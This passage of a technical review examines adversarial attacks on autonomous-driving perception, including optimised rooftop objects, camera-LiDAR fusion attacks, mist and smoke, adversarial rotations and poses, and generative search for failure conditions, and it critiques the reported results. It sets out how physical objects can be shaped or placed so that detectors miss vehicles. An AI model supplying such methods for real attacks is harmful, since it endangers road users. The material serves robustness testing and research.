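Their attacks did better on every detector, but on PointPillars the improvement came from their optimiser rather than their new raw-score loss. Tu and colleagues' IoU-weighted loss cut average precision by 36.3% with its original settings and by 46.5% with the new optimiser, slightly more than the raw-score loss did.

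### Transfer from one detector to another

The plain sphere also serves as a baseline for judging transfer. It cut PointPillars' average precision by 26.3%. Objects optimised on Voxel-RCNN cut it by 24% to 25%, and a black-box search that used PV-RCNN as a substitute for PointPillars cut it by about 26%, so optimising the shape added nothing in either case.

An object made on PointRCNN did far better, cutting PointPillars' precision by up to 57.3%, more than the attacks that used PointPillars' own gradients. As with moved points in whole scans, the white-box result isn't the worst case. Cheng and colleagues found that an object's smoothness and volume had no consistent effect on how well it transferred, but objects that covered a larger area in plan view consistently reduced plan-view precision more on other detectors.

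They then placed the objects made on KITTI into a simulated dataset from CARLA, where the optimised objects still caused failures. PointRCNN lost 61.9% of its precision with the optimised object and 48.3% with the sphere. On the other three detectors with a sphere result, PV-RCNN, Voxel-RCNN and SECOND, the sphere did slightly more damage than the raw-score object.

Another test used PointPillars as the detector in four CARLA driving scenarios. In the first, a car cuts in ahead of the vehicle. In the others, the vehicle follows a car, follows a car while avoiding an obstacle, or overtakes a blocking car to keep following one farther ahead. Each table cell gives mean average precision first without added sensor noise, then with it.

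| Object on the car | Cut-in | Following | Following with obstacle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Plain sphere | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.56 / 0.37 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.33 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.32 |
| Raw-score attack | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.42 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.21 |

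In the cut-in scenario without noise, the sphere has little effect and the optimised shape causes nearly all of the drop in precision. With noise, the sphere alone lowers precision from 0.73 to 0.41. Oddly, noise improved detection of unaltered cars in three of the four scenarios. Cheng and colleagues don't explain this, and it makes the noisy results harder to interpret. These figures measure only detection, not whether the vehicle would have braked in time.

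Finally, they 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They describe the trial as evidence that the simulated attack also works in the physical world, but they give no detection rates for it. They left physical tests out of their standard protocol because such tests are expensive and hard to reproduce.

### Fooling the camera as well

MSF-ADV, an attack from the 2021 study by Cao and colleagues, challenges the assumption that at least one sensor will still detect the object. While a sticker can fool a camera but barely changes a laser scan, changing an object's shape alters both the points and the pixels, so a single object can be used to attack both sensors at once.

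MSF-ADV starts from a normal object, such as a traffic cone, and deforms it to look slightly worn or broken. At each step it simulates the laser scan and the camera image from the sensors' actual mounting positions, so that the two views agree. Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two open-source systems in the test, use separate networks for the two sensors and combine their outputs with fixed rules. Those rules can't recover an object that neither network reports, so the attack minimises the sum of the two networks' confidences.

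The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time with three types of object, each tested in 100 KITTI scenes. Objects made for one system's fusion method fooled another's about 75% of the time. In simulation, an Apollo vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

The physical evidence is weaker for the two sensors together than for LiDAR alone. A full-size vehicle with a LiDAR missed the printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The test with both sensors used a miniature setup, where the object went undetected at 85% to 90% of 20 positions. Nearly all of these results also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the networks.

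In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) again put an object on a car's roof, and optimised its colours as well as its shape. They attacked MMF, which extracts features from the camera image, projects them into 3D and combines them with the LiDAR features inside one network. They used KITTI and a larger private dataset called XENITH. The table gives the percentage of previously detected cars that the object hid.

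| Detector | What the search targeted | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| LiDAR and camera | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| LiDAR and camera | LiDAR features | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| LiDAR and camera | Camera features | 26.1 | 42.8 |
| LiDAR and camera | Both | 32.8 | 43.2 |

Adding a camera protected the detector against attacks on its LiDAR features, and an object aimed at them did little better than a random one. But the camera features were easier to attack, and aiming at them alone produced most of the attack's effect. Tu and colleagues conclude that camera input makes the detector more vulnerable overall. The XENITH results support this, since adding the camera raised the attack's success rate from 23.8% to 43.2%. On KITTI the rate rose by less than one percentage point, so the camera made little difference there.

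The object also made the detector report vehicles far away on empty road. A camera pixel has no depth, so two things far apart on the road can be neighbours in the image. If the software matches a pixel on the object to a laser point 40 metres behind it, it assigns the misleading camera features to that distant point. Small timing differences make these mismatches more likely, because the LiDAR sweeps continuously while the camera captures the whole image at once.

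*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar imbalance with radar in place of LiDAR. It tested five fusion designs, and changes to the camera image harmed object detection much more than changes to the radar points did. Both studies suggest that a second sensor helps only if the system can detect when the camera is unreliable.

### Choosing the position instead of the shape

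The unaltered couch in the rooftop study hid 23% of cars, so an attacker may not need a special shape. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues searched for locations where ordinary objects would mislead the detector. According to *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, their attack can use any object with a reflective surface, such as a commercial drone.

This search is much smaller, with three coordinates per object compared with 486 for the rooftop mesh. The attacker also doesn't have to print anything, but does have to keep the object in place, and a hovering drone would have to follow a moving target.

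### Shapes that survive in the real world

Newer work tries to make objects less conspicuous or more reliable once built. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, cites AE-Morpher, a 2024 method that aims to make adversarial objects more physically robust by reconstructing them. *OBJVanish* (2025) argues that earlier meshes are easy to notice because they have no recognisable identity, so it generates objects from text descriptions. To find out what makes a person hard to detect, it varied the attributes of 3D pedestrian models, placed them in CARLA scenes and ran LiDAR detectors on the results. This lets the search vary more than geometry, but a pedestrian model that detectors miss in CARLA still has to be tested with a real sensor.

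Mist and smoke have no fixed shape to optimise. *A New Adversarial Perspective* recorded both around a real car with a 32-line LiDAR. For the mist, the sensor stood 10 metres from the car, and the researchers varied the water pressure and the distance between the spray and the car. They trained a generative network on the recordings, used it to produce short sequences of mist and smoke, and merged these into scans from KITTI and nuScenes. Where a mist point and a car point lay in the same direction from the sensor, they kept only the nearer one.

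Mist hid 86% to 95% of previously detected cars on KITTI, depending on the detector, and 83% to 93% on nuScenes. Smoke hid 76% to 93% across the two datasets. The attack added mist only to the laser data, yet the highest figure, 95.3%, was for Focals Conv-F, which also uses camera images.

These rates depend on where the mist sits. Mist on two sides of each car hid 87% of cars from TED, a KITTI detector, while mist on one long side hid 61%. In a separate test with mist on one side, turning the mist cloud by 40 degrees reduced the success rate against TED from 56% to between 25% and 32%. A real cloud drifts, so an attacker couldn't hold it at the most damaging angle for long.

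The recordings are real, but the attacks took place in software. It is also unclear how much the detectors misread the data they received, because dense mist replaces many of the car's points and leaves them less of the car to detect. Deleting the same points without adding mist would show how much of the failure comes from the missing points and how much from the mist's own returns.

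## Changing an object's shape or pose

Three numbers give a drone's position, and three more give its orientation, usually as angles of yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). A search over these six numbers can put a familiar object in an awkward pose, but it can't change the object's shape.

Limits on how far each point may move are misleading in such a test. Suppose a lorry 8 metres long turns by 5° about a vertical axis through its middle. The distances between points on the lorry stay the same, but a point at the end, 4 metres from the axis, moves 2 × 4 × sin 2.5°, or 0.35 metres. The 10-centimetre limit that Zhang, Hou and Yuan used on whole scans would rule this out, since it allows a turn of only 1.4°. Yet the same limit would let every point on the lorry's flat side move 10 centimetres in or out at random, which would badly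 crumple the panel and change thousands of the distances between its points.

Tests of shape and pose therefore cap the angle in degrees instead, limit how much the distances within the object change, or allow only shapes that a network has learned from real examples.

### Rotating a point cloud

A change that preserves every distance within an object is an isometry:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖ for all points x and y

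Shifts, rotations and mirror images all preserve the distances between an object's points. Classifiers usually centre each object first, which cancels any shift. A rotation or mirror image multiplies every point by a 3 × 3 matrix A with AᵀA = I, where I is the identity matrix.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, searched for rotations that fool four classifiers, including PointNet and DGCNN. Their black-box attack divides the combinations of three rotation angles into 64 cells and keeps a running estimate of the success rate in each. It uses Thompson sampling, which usually draws the next rotation from a cell where earlier ones worked. On ModelNet40, one rotation per object fooled the classifiers 80% to 93% of the time. With up to ten rotations per object, the rate was 96% to 98%. These rates exclude objects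 that the classifier already got wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained all four classifiers on shapes turned at random about the vertical axis, so most of the failures probably come from tipping objects over. This makes the result less relevant to roads, where a car rarely tips by more than a few degrees. A traffic cone is a better example because it often ends up on its side, and Zhao and colleagues show a rotated cone that PointNet misclassified.

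Zhao and colleagues' white-box attack starts with a rotation and, if that fails, uses gradients to adjust all nine numbers in its matrix, A, so the result is no longer a pure rotation. They measure the distortion by the largest eigenvalue in absolute value of AᵀA − I, which is the largest proportional change in squared length along any direction. A value of 0.2 means that lengths along some direction have grown by about 10% or shrunk by about 11%.

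The table shows the percentage of objects that fooled PointNet when the starting rotation had to stay within a given range.

| Limit on each angle | Pure rotation | Rotation, then distortion if needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| ±22.5° | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5 | 99.8 |
| ±5.6° | 18.0 | 98.2 |
| ±2.8° | 5.5 | 95.5 |

Zhao and colleagues present the last figure as a success rate above 95% "within an imperceptible rotation range", but rotation alone accounts for only 5.5%. The other successes needed distortion, with an average value of 0.36, enough to make an object 16% longer or 20% shorter in one direction. The largest value, 2.6, made one object almost twice as long. PointNet was fairly robust to small rotations but much less robust to stretching.

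They also report that their attacks, unlike earlier ones that moved individual points, transfer strongly from one classifier to another. Objects altered to fool PointNet fooled DGCNN 80.6% of the time. However, a single rotation from the black-box attack fooled DGCNN 79.6% of the time without using PointNet. Across all twelve pairs of classifiers, the transferred attacks ranged from slightly worse than this baseline to about ten percentage points better. Most of the apparent transfer occurs because almost any large rotation easily fools these networks.

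Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, wanted a white-box attack that stays a pure rotation, so they apply the gradient to the angles instead of the matrix. For a turn φ about the vertical axis, the slope of the loss L is

∂L/∂φ = Σ (xᵢ · ∂L/∂yᵢ − yᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ)

This is the formula for torque, with the loss gradient at each point in place of a force. Points farther from the axis have more effect, and the part of a gradient that points towards or away from the axis has none. At each step, the attack calculates the slope of the loss for rotation about each of the three axes and turns the object slightly about the axis with the steepest slope. It starts from a random orientation, which makes it less likely to settle on the same few angles.

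The attack fooled PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN 98.5% to 99.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that this beats both of Zhao and colleagues' attacks, but the figures they quote for those attacks match the results for only two sampled rotations and seven gradient steps. With 1,000 gradient steps, Zhao and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded 98.9% to 100% of the time, though with distortion allowed. After Wang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on adversarial rotations, their attack succeeded only 7% to 13% of the time.

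All of these experiments rotate complete shapes. Rotating part of a road scan is less realistic. If a tester rotated the points on a car by 180°, they would lie on the car's far side and leave its near side empty, which no sensor could record. A realistic test has to rotate a model of the whole car and simulate the scan again.

### Turning objects in front of a camera

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested camera images in this way in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought 30 detailed 3D models, 20 of them vehicles, and rendered them in different poses against a plain background. They mainly tested Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

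Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of the objects in ordinary upright views. When Alcorn and colleagues chose all six pose numbers at random, it recognised the median object in only 3.1% of poses. The headline claim that Inception-v3 misclassifies 97% of an object's "pose space" comes from this test. That percentage depends on the ranges they drew from, which made an upside-down school bus as likely as an upright one and put some objects so far from the camera that they appeared very small. Most correct answers came from objects close to the camera.

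A second experiment by Alcorn and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary driving. They started from poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 10.3° of yaw, 8.0° of pitch or 9.2° of roll. A sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in the area of the box around the object could also cause an error. The true minimum rotations could be smaller, because 100 random angles over a full circle are 3.6° apart on average. But the starting poses came from the random search, so many may already have been unusual views that the classifier only just got right.

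As with the rotation attacks, the transfer rate for these failures needs a baseline. AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, but it also misclassified 99.7% of random poses of the same objects. Knowing that a pose had fooled Inception-v3 therefore barely helped predict whether it would fool AlexNet.

The comparison with the detector YOLOv3 is more informative. YOLOv3 correctly detected 81% of objects in poses that Inception-v3 recognised, but only 24.5% in poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. It did worst on the large vehicles, finding the school bus in 4 of 1,350 failing poses and the moving van in 15. But it correctly labelled a pair of jeans as a person in 70% of them.

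Alcorn and colleagues also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and reproduced them with their 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the renderings too. So these poses do occur in the real world, but the photographs can't show how often, because they were chosen for causing errors.

### Gradients, finite differences and random search

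A search for a pose that makes the network fail can use gradients only if they pass through the renderer as well as the network. In an ordinary renderer, each pixel takes the colour of the nearest triangle that covers it. If the triangle moves slightly, the pixel usually keeps the same colour, but its colour jumps when an edge crosses it. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A differentiable renderer replaces each jump with a gradual change, so the software can calculate how each pixel's colour would change if the triangle moved.

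Finite differences avoid this problem by slightly raising and lowering each pose number and rendering the scene both times. Random search is simpler still, since it tries new poses and keeps the best.

Alcorn and colleagues compared all three on a targeted attack, which aims to make Inception-v3 give a particular wrong label. Each search began from the best of 300 random poses and then ran for 100 steps.

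| Search method | Target label reached (%) | Median confidence in the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78 | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92 | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32 | 0.22 |

The finite-difference search rendered about 1,800 images, compared with 100 for random search after the shared start, a difference that isn't clear from the table. It rendered more because Alcorn and colleagues describe each angle by its sine and cosine, which gives nine numbers in total, and each number needs two renderings per step. Random search might have closed part of the performance gap if it had rendered as many images.

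The differentiable renderer may have done poorly because its gradients were noisy and its images were of lower quality. Even an exact gradient can point the wrong way for the real image if the renderer is only approximate. Alcorn and colleagues also had to use slightly different lighting and camera settings, so they warn that the result isn't directly comparable. The differentiable renderer was also several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary one.

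All gradient methods can also get stuck at a local optimum, a pose where every small change makes the attack worse even though a better pose exists elsewhere. The risk is high here because the classifier's output changes sharply and irregularly as an object turns. In one plot of pitch against roll, Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles at 83% of the sampled poses, and the recognised poses formed small, separate regions. Starting from many random poses reduces the risk, and this is practical because only six numbers describe a pose.

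A differentiable renderer becomes more useful as the number of variables grows. Finite differences over the 486 numbers of the rooftop mesh would need 972 renderings per step. A differentiable renderer gives the gradient for any number of variables in one backward pass.

Zeng and colleagues used both methods for this reason. A differentiable renderer handled lighting, material and surface normals (the direction the surface faces at each pixel). It couldn't handle rotation or shifts, so for those they used finite differences with Blender, an ordinary renderer that produces better images. The table shows attack success rates with the differentiable renderer, in percent, on two image classifiers. No attack could change any pixel value by more than 18 on a scale of 0 to 255.

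| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface normals | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Normals, lighting and material together | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Changes to surface normals account for nearly all the success of the combined attack. But the attack sets the normals separately at each pixel, so the shading may not match any solid object. Lighting and material, which change many pixels together, were much harder to exploit within the same limit. Zeng and colleagues tried to reproduce successful pixel attacks by changing the normals, lighting and material, and found it almost impossible. A network's weakness to pixel noise is therefore poor evidence that it will fail under changes that could happen in a real scene.

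Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, avoided the problem with surface normals by moving the corners of a mesh, which always describes an actual surface. They gave the objects a uniform surface colour, so only shape and shading could affect the classifier. To keep the change subtle, they penalise differences between the movements of neighbouring corners:

Σ ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖², summed over all pairs of connected corners i and q

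Here Δvᵢ is how far corner i has moved. The penalty is zero for shifting the whole object, small for bending it gently, and large for a single spike. This comes closer to measuring a change of shape than a limit on each point does, although it still penalizes rotation.

With the camera and light fixed, Xiao and colleagues made two classifiers give a chosen wrong label at least 99.8% of the time on average. They had selected views in which the classifiers recognised every original object. Optimising a mesh over several views at once made the attack succeed more often from other viewpoints.

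They then tried to fool a classifier through a photorealistic renderer whose gradients and settings they didn't know. They estimated the camera position by matching the object's outline, and then the lighting by matching its brightness. Finally, they attacked through the differentiable renderer, varying both estimates slightly so that the attack wouldn't depend on exact values. They report that the resulting meshes can also fool the classifier in the photorealistic images.

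### From one failing view to a region

A tester can learn little about the danger on the road from a single failing view, because a vehicle's sensors may never record the object from exactly that angle. Suppose a car is turning across a junction at 30° per second and a sensor records it ten times a second, so it turns 3° between recordings. If the detector fails only within a 0.5° range, the car will usually pass through that range between two recordings, but if the range is 20° wide, the detector will miss the car six or seven times in a row.

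Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, map how a network's behaviour changes with quantities such as the object's angle. The maps show how wide each failing region is and whether regions join up, which a list of failing poses can't show. They found that networks trained on the same data with similar accuracy can differ in how robust they are over these maps, which a tester would miss by comparing only accuracy on ordinary photographs.

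Maps become impractical as the number of variables grows. At intervals of 1°, mapping one angle takes 360 renderings, two take about 130,000 and three take about 47 million. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore also search directly for regions where the network is reliable. They describe a region by a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and derive formulas for which way to move each bound. This avoids rendering the whole space, but the resulting region is always a box, while a real safe region may have an irregular edge.

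ViewFool learns a distribution of viewpoints that cause failures. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), it adds a term for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Without such a term, the search could put all its weight on the single worst viewpoint. The same paper criticises ViewFool for finding too little variety. GMVFool, from Ruan, Dong and colleagues' *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), instead uses a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, so it can cover separate groups of failing views, such as those from directly above and from low behind. BBGAN, the generative network that Hamdi and colleagues trained to sample failing settings, has a similar aim.

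ViewFool uses a neural radiance field, or NeRF, instead of a purchased 3D model. A NeRF is a network trained on photographs of an object to predict the colour and density at every point in space, which makes it possible to render the object from viewpoints that nobody photographed. However, the search may favour viewpoints far from any photograph, where the reconstruction is worst. The classifier may then be failing because the image is blurred, not because the view is unusual.

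Gaussian splatting, a newer method, builds the scene from many soft coloured ellipsoids and renders it much faster, which makes it practical to test many viewpoints in a reconstructed street. A tester can move only the camera to test viewpoint, or move all of a vehicle's ellipsoids together to test pose. If the search can also change the ellipsoids' colours, it can give the vehicle a misleading texture, and the tester can no longer conclude that shape or viewpoint caused a failure. Moving a vehicle also exposes surfaces and road that the original camera did not capture, so the reconstruction may contain holes or smears that the search can exploit.

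### Vehicles that stay vehicles

In driving, the most useful failures to find involve objects that could really be on the road. Chen, Chen and colleagues at Cruise, a self-driving car company, searched for cars that still look like cars but are hard for a LiDAR detector to detect (*SHIFT3D*, 2023).

Their shapes come from DeepSDF, a network trained on computer models of cars. It takes a shape code z of 256 numbers and a 3D point x, and outputs a value g(z, x) that is zero on the car's surface, negative inside it and positive outside. Changing the code changes the whole surface smoothly, for example by lowering the roof or lengthening the bonnet. The code has about half as many numbers as the rooftop mesh. More importantly, DeepSDF has learned to turn codes into cars, whereas moving the corners of a mesh can produce almost any shape.

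Chen and colleagues place the car in a recorded scan and, as in LiDAR-Adv, take the laser beams from the recorded points. If the car blocks a beam, they move that beam's point onto the car's surface. For 40 steps, they run the detector, change the code to lower the detector's confidence, and simulate the scan again. The loss resembles the one in Tu and colleagues' rooftop attack, but it penalises distance from the original code instead of roughness.

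The simulation finds each surface point by repeatedly halving an interval on the beam, which has no useful gradient. But the point must satisfy g(z, x) = 0 however the code changes, and this is enough to calculate how it moves. If the point lies at distance k along a beam with direction e, then

dk/dz = −(∂g/∂z) / (e · ∂g/∂x)

The numerator is how much g changes at that point when the code changes. The denominator is how quickly g changes along the beam, so it is close to zero when the beam grazes the surface. A slight change to the car's side can therefore move a point far along such a beam.

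Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of car in 500 scenes from the Waymo dataset. Each car was 15 to 50 metres from the sensor and faced a random direction. They searched for a difficult shape and, in a separate experiment, a difficult pose. The pose search could move the car by up to 4 metres and turn it freely, but tip it by no more than 5.7°. As a control, they changed the shape code by the same amount in a random direction, or drew a random pose within the same limits.

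They report the area under a curve that shows the share of cars detected at each confidence threshold from 0 to 1. This area equals the detector's average confidence in the car, with a missed car counted as zero. The table shows this area for PointPillars.

| Car | Unchanged | Random shape | Searched shape | Random pose | Searched pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupe | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.466 | 0.683 | 0.580 |
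| Sports car | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.448 | 0.705 | 0.574 |
| SUV | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.571 |
| Convertible | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.390 | 0.611 | 0.489 |
| Estate car | 0.779 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.713 | 0.648 |

The searched shapes lowered average confidence by 0.27 to 0.31, while random changes of the same size lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.06, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Average confidence is not a miss rate, because an average of 0.47 could mean that the detector misses half of the cars completely or that it finds all of them with moderate confidence. Chen and colleagues also count a car as detected if any box has its centre within 5 metres, so a missed car could count as detected because of a box around a neighbouring car.

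Each searched shape seems to belong to a broad group of shapes that are almost equally difficult for the detector. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the searched codes, average confidence rose by at most 0.005. They describe the noise as about 5% of the size of the original change, but this compares the typical noise in one number with the length of the whole change. Over 256 numbers, the noise adds up to about 80% of that length. The shapes also remained difficult in other scenes and at other distances and angles.

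Chen and colleagues noticed that cars with a low chassis often fooled the detector. In the pose search, the detector tended to fail when the car was close to trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles, or partly behind them. The search could move a car as well as turn it, so its results don't show how much orientation matters by itself.

This difference may explain why the shapes transferred to another detector better than the poses did. Chen and colleagues repeated the searches on SST, a transformer-based detector, and tested the results on PointPillars. The shapes lowered PointPillars' confidence by 0.16 to 0.22, which is 59% to 76% of the effect of shapes made for PointPillars and far more than the effect of random shapes. For four of the five cars, poses found on SST left PointPillars' confidence within about 0.03 of its value for random poses. Only the SUV showed a clear difference, at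 0.66 compared with 0.72 for random poses, though Chen and colleagues describe the transfer of poses as high. A low chassis may be difficult for both detectors, while the difficulty of a particular spot beside a fence may be specific to one.

Nobody has built these cars. In the simulation, every beam that hits one returns to the sensor, but real black paint and glass would return fewer points. Chen and colleagues say most of the shapes look meaningful, but they did not ask independent viewers to judge them.

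To link the shapes to real traffic, they reconstructed 8,000 vehicles from Waymo scans and looked for the closest match to each searched shape. They placed each match in the same pose as the searched car and report that the detector had lower confidence in the match than in the original model. In one example, its confidence was 0.41 for the original SUV, zero for the searched shape and 0.07 for the closest real vehicle. However, some matches looked quite different from the searched shape. The test also lacked a control group of vehicles picked at random from the same 8,000, which it needed because vehicles reconstructed from partial scans may be harder to detect in general than clean computer models.

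## Learning the range of conditions in which a system fails

Hamdi and colleagues designed BBGAN (black-box generative adversarial network) to learn the whole distribution of settings that make a system fail (the "fooling distribution"), rather than just a list of difficult cars or poses. It needs only a score for the system's performance in each setting, so a tester can use it without gradients from the system or the simulator.

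### Training a generator on the worst settings

In BBGAN, the tester first draws N settings uniformly at random from the allowed ranges, runs the system on each one and records its score Q. The tester then keeps the 100 settings with the lowest scores, provided they count as failures.

The 100 kept settings become the training data for a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks that compete. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a setting μ. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a given setting came from the kept set and not from the generator. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

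E[log D(μ)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over the kept settings and the second is over the random inputs. If D gives a generated setting a probability of 0.1, that setting contributes log 0.9, or −0.11. If the generator improves until D cannot distinguish generated settings from kept ones, the probability rises to 0.5 and the contribution falls to −0.69. The generator therefore learns to produce settings that resemble the kept ones.

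Once trained, the generator can propose new settings in very little time. This is useful because scoring the system is the slow step. One score in the driving test takes about 15 minutes, so 1,000 scores take about 250 hours.

Hamdi and colleagues then repeat the process, a step they call boosting. They score settings from the first generator, add them to the original sample, keep the lowest-scoring 100 again and train a second generator on those. To save time, they score only a tenth as many new settings as there were in the original sample and count each one five times, which makes the sample half as large again. If the second generator's 100 training examples all come from the new settings, they may include only 20 different ones.

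### Detection, driving and drone racing

In the detection test, YOLOv3 looks for one object in a rendered urban scene. The eight parameters are the camera's distance, two angles for the camera, two for the light and three numbers for the object's colour. Hamdi and colleagues made 20,000 renderings for each of 12 object classes, choosing a 3D model from the class at random each time.

In the driving test, a network steers a car using camera images and commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". Hamdi and colleagues varied the camera's height, its pitch and the weather, and scored 1,000 settings for each of three tasks: driving straight, taking one curve and navigating between two random points.

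In the third test, a drone races around a track whose shape depends on three, four or five points. Each point has two coordinates, so the search covers six, eight or ten numbers. Gates are evenly spaced along the track, and the drone fails if it passes 70% or fewer of them. This test also used 1,000 settings per track type.

Hamdi and colleagues compared BBGAN with several simpler methods. One fits a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the 100 kept settings and samples from it. Gaussian process regression learns from all the scored settings, not just the worst, and predicts the score of an untried setting from the scores of similar ones. It then selects the new settings with the lowest predicted scores. Bayesian optimisation uses such predictions to decide which setting to run next. They ran it for 10,000 steps per class in the detection test but left it out of the other tests because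 of the computation it required.

The table shows the percentage of each method's settings that made the system fail.

| Method | Detection, 12 classes | Straight | One curve | Navigation | Racing, 3 points | Racing, 4 points | Racing, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7 | 8 | 18 | 48 | 22 | 30 | 16 |
| Single Gaussian | 47.0 | 54 | 30 | 64 | 49 | 56 | 29 |
| Gaussian process regression | 45.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 94 | 44 |
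| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BBGAN | 74.5 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 42 | 94 | 86 |
| BBGAN with boosting | 80.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 98 | 92 |

With three parameters, regression did as well as boosted BBGAN on all three driving tasks, so the extra computation for BBGAN's generator brought no benefit there. A grid of ten values per parameter would take only 1,000 runs for these tasks, compared with 100 million for eight parameters. BBGAN did clearly better in detection, where regression did no better than random sampling, and on the five-point tracks, where regression's settings made the drone fail only 44% of the time.

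In the random baseline for detection, 45.7% of test settings failed, but only 37.1% of the 20,000 renderings per class did, even though both sets were sampled uniformly at random. This gap is unexplained, and with 250 test settings for each of 12 classes, it is very unlikely to be chance. BBGAN's advantage over random sampling could therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

Boosting raised the average failure rate in detection but lowered it for five of the 12 classes. For cars, the rate fell from 81.6% to 67.4%. Hamdi and colleagues argue mathematically that boosting should not raise the system's average score, but they assume that each generator accurately reproduces its training settings.

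### All the failures or only the worst?

A generator can have a high failure rate without having found many different failures. YOLOv3 failed on 2,920 of the 20,000 bicycle renderings (14.6%), and BBGAN trained on the worst 100 of those failures, or 3.4%. For trucks, YOLOv3's failure rate was 56.8%, so BBGAN trained on less than 1% of about 11,360 failures.

In the driving test, by contrast, 106 of 1,000 settings (10.6%) failed in straight driving, so the worst 100 made up nearly all the failures. In the navigation task, 463 settings failed, so the worst 100 made up about 22% of the failures.

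Hamdi and colleagues argue that BBGAN learns the whole fooling distribution as the number of kept settings grows without limit. Their argument treats all failures as equally good examples, but in the experiments they rank failures by score and always keep the worst 100. If they had rendered 200,000 bicycles instead of 20,000 and still kept 100, the training set would have been less representative, because it would have held only the worst 0.3% of the failures.

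They also relax the goal before training. The original definition requires the generator's settings to match the full set of failures. The relaxed version minimises the system's average score and requires only that every generated setting make the system fail. A generator that always produced the same setting would satisfy it if the system scored badly enough there.

Mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of outputs, is a common fault in GANs. Hamdi and colleagues checked for it by looking at the generated images and tracks, plotting the generated settings, comparing each setting with its nearest neighbour in the training data, and measuring how much the settings varied. The nearest-neighbour comparison shows that the generator doesn't just copy its training data, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a generator that kept repeating one new setting would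 also pass.

In the fourth and more informative check, Hamdi and colleagues measured the spread of the generated settings by calculating the standard deviation of each parameter and averaging these values. The parameters range from −1 to 1, so uniform sampling over the full range gives about 0.577. The table shows the spread for five of the tests.

| Settings | Detection | Straight | One curve | Navigation | Racing, 5 points |
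|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full random sample | 0.577 | 0.198 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.548 | 0.087 | 0.528 | 0.439 | 0.568 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.492 | 0.014 | 0.268 | 0.700 | 0.486 |
| BBGAN | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.137 | 0.202 |
| BBGAN with boosting | 0.100 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.003 |

On the one-curve task, boosted BBGAN has a spread of 0.001, so its settings are practically identical. Its 100% failure rate there comes from repeating what is essentially one failure. Hamdi and colleagues describe the check as making sure that the spread is not zero, but near-identical settings can pass that check.

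The single-Gaussian row approximates the spread of the 100 kept settings, because a Gaussian fitted to a set of numbers has about the same standard deviation as the set. In detection, this spread was 0.548, almost as wide as the random sample's 0.577. The first BBGAN generator reduced it to 0.119. Most of the loss of variety therefore seems to come from training the generator rather than from selecting the worst 100 settings.

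The Gaussian, by contrast, is broad enough to include many settings where the detector works, which explains why its failure rate was little better than random. Regression was the best compromise on the navigation task, with a 100% failure rate and a spread of 0.700. A spread above 0.577 suggests that the system fails near both ends of some parameter's range. Boosted BBGAN's spread of 0.058 is too small for it to have covered both ends.

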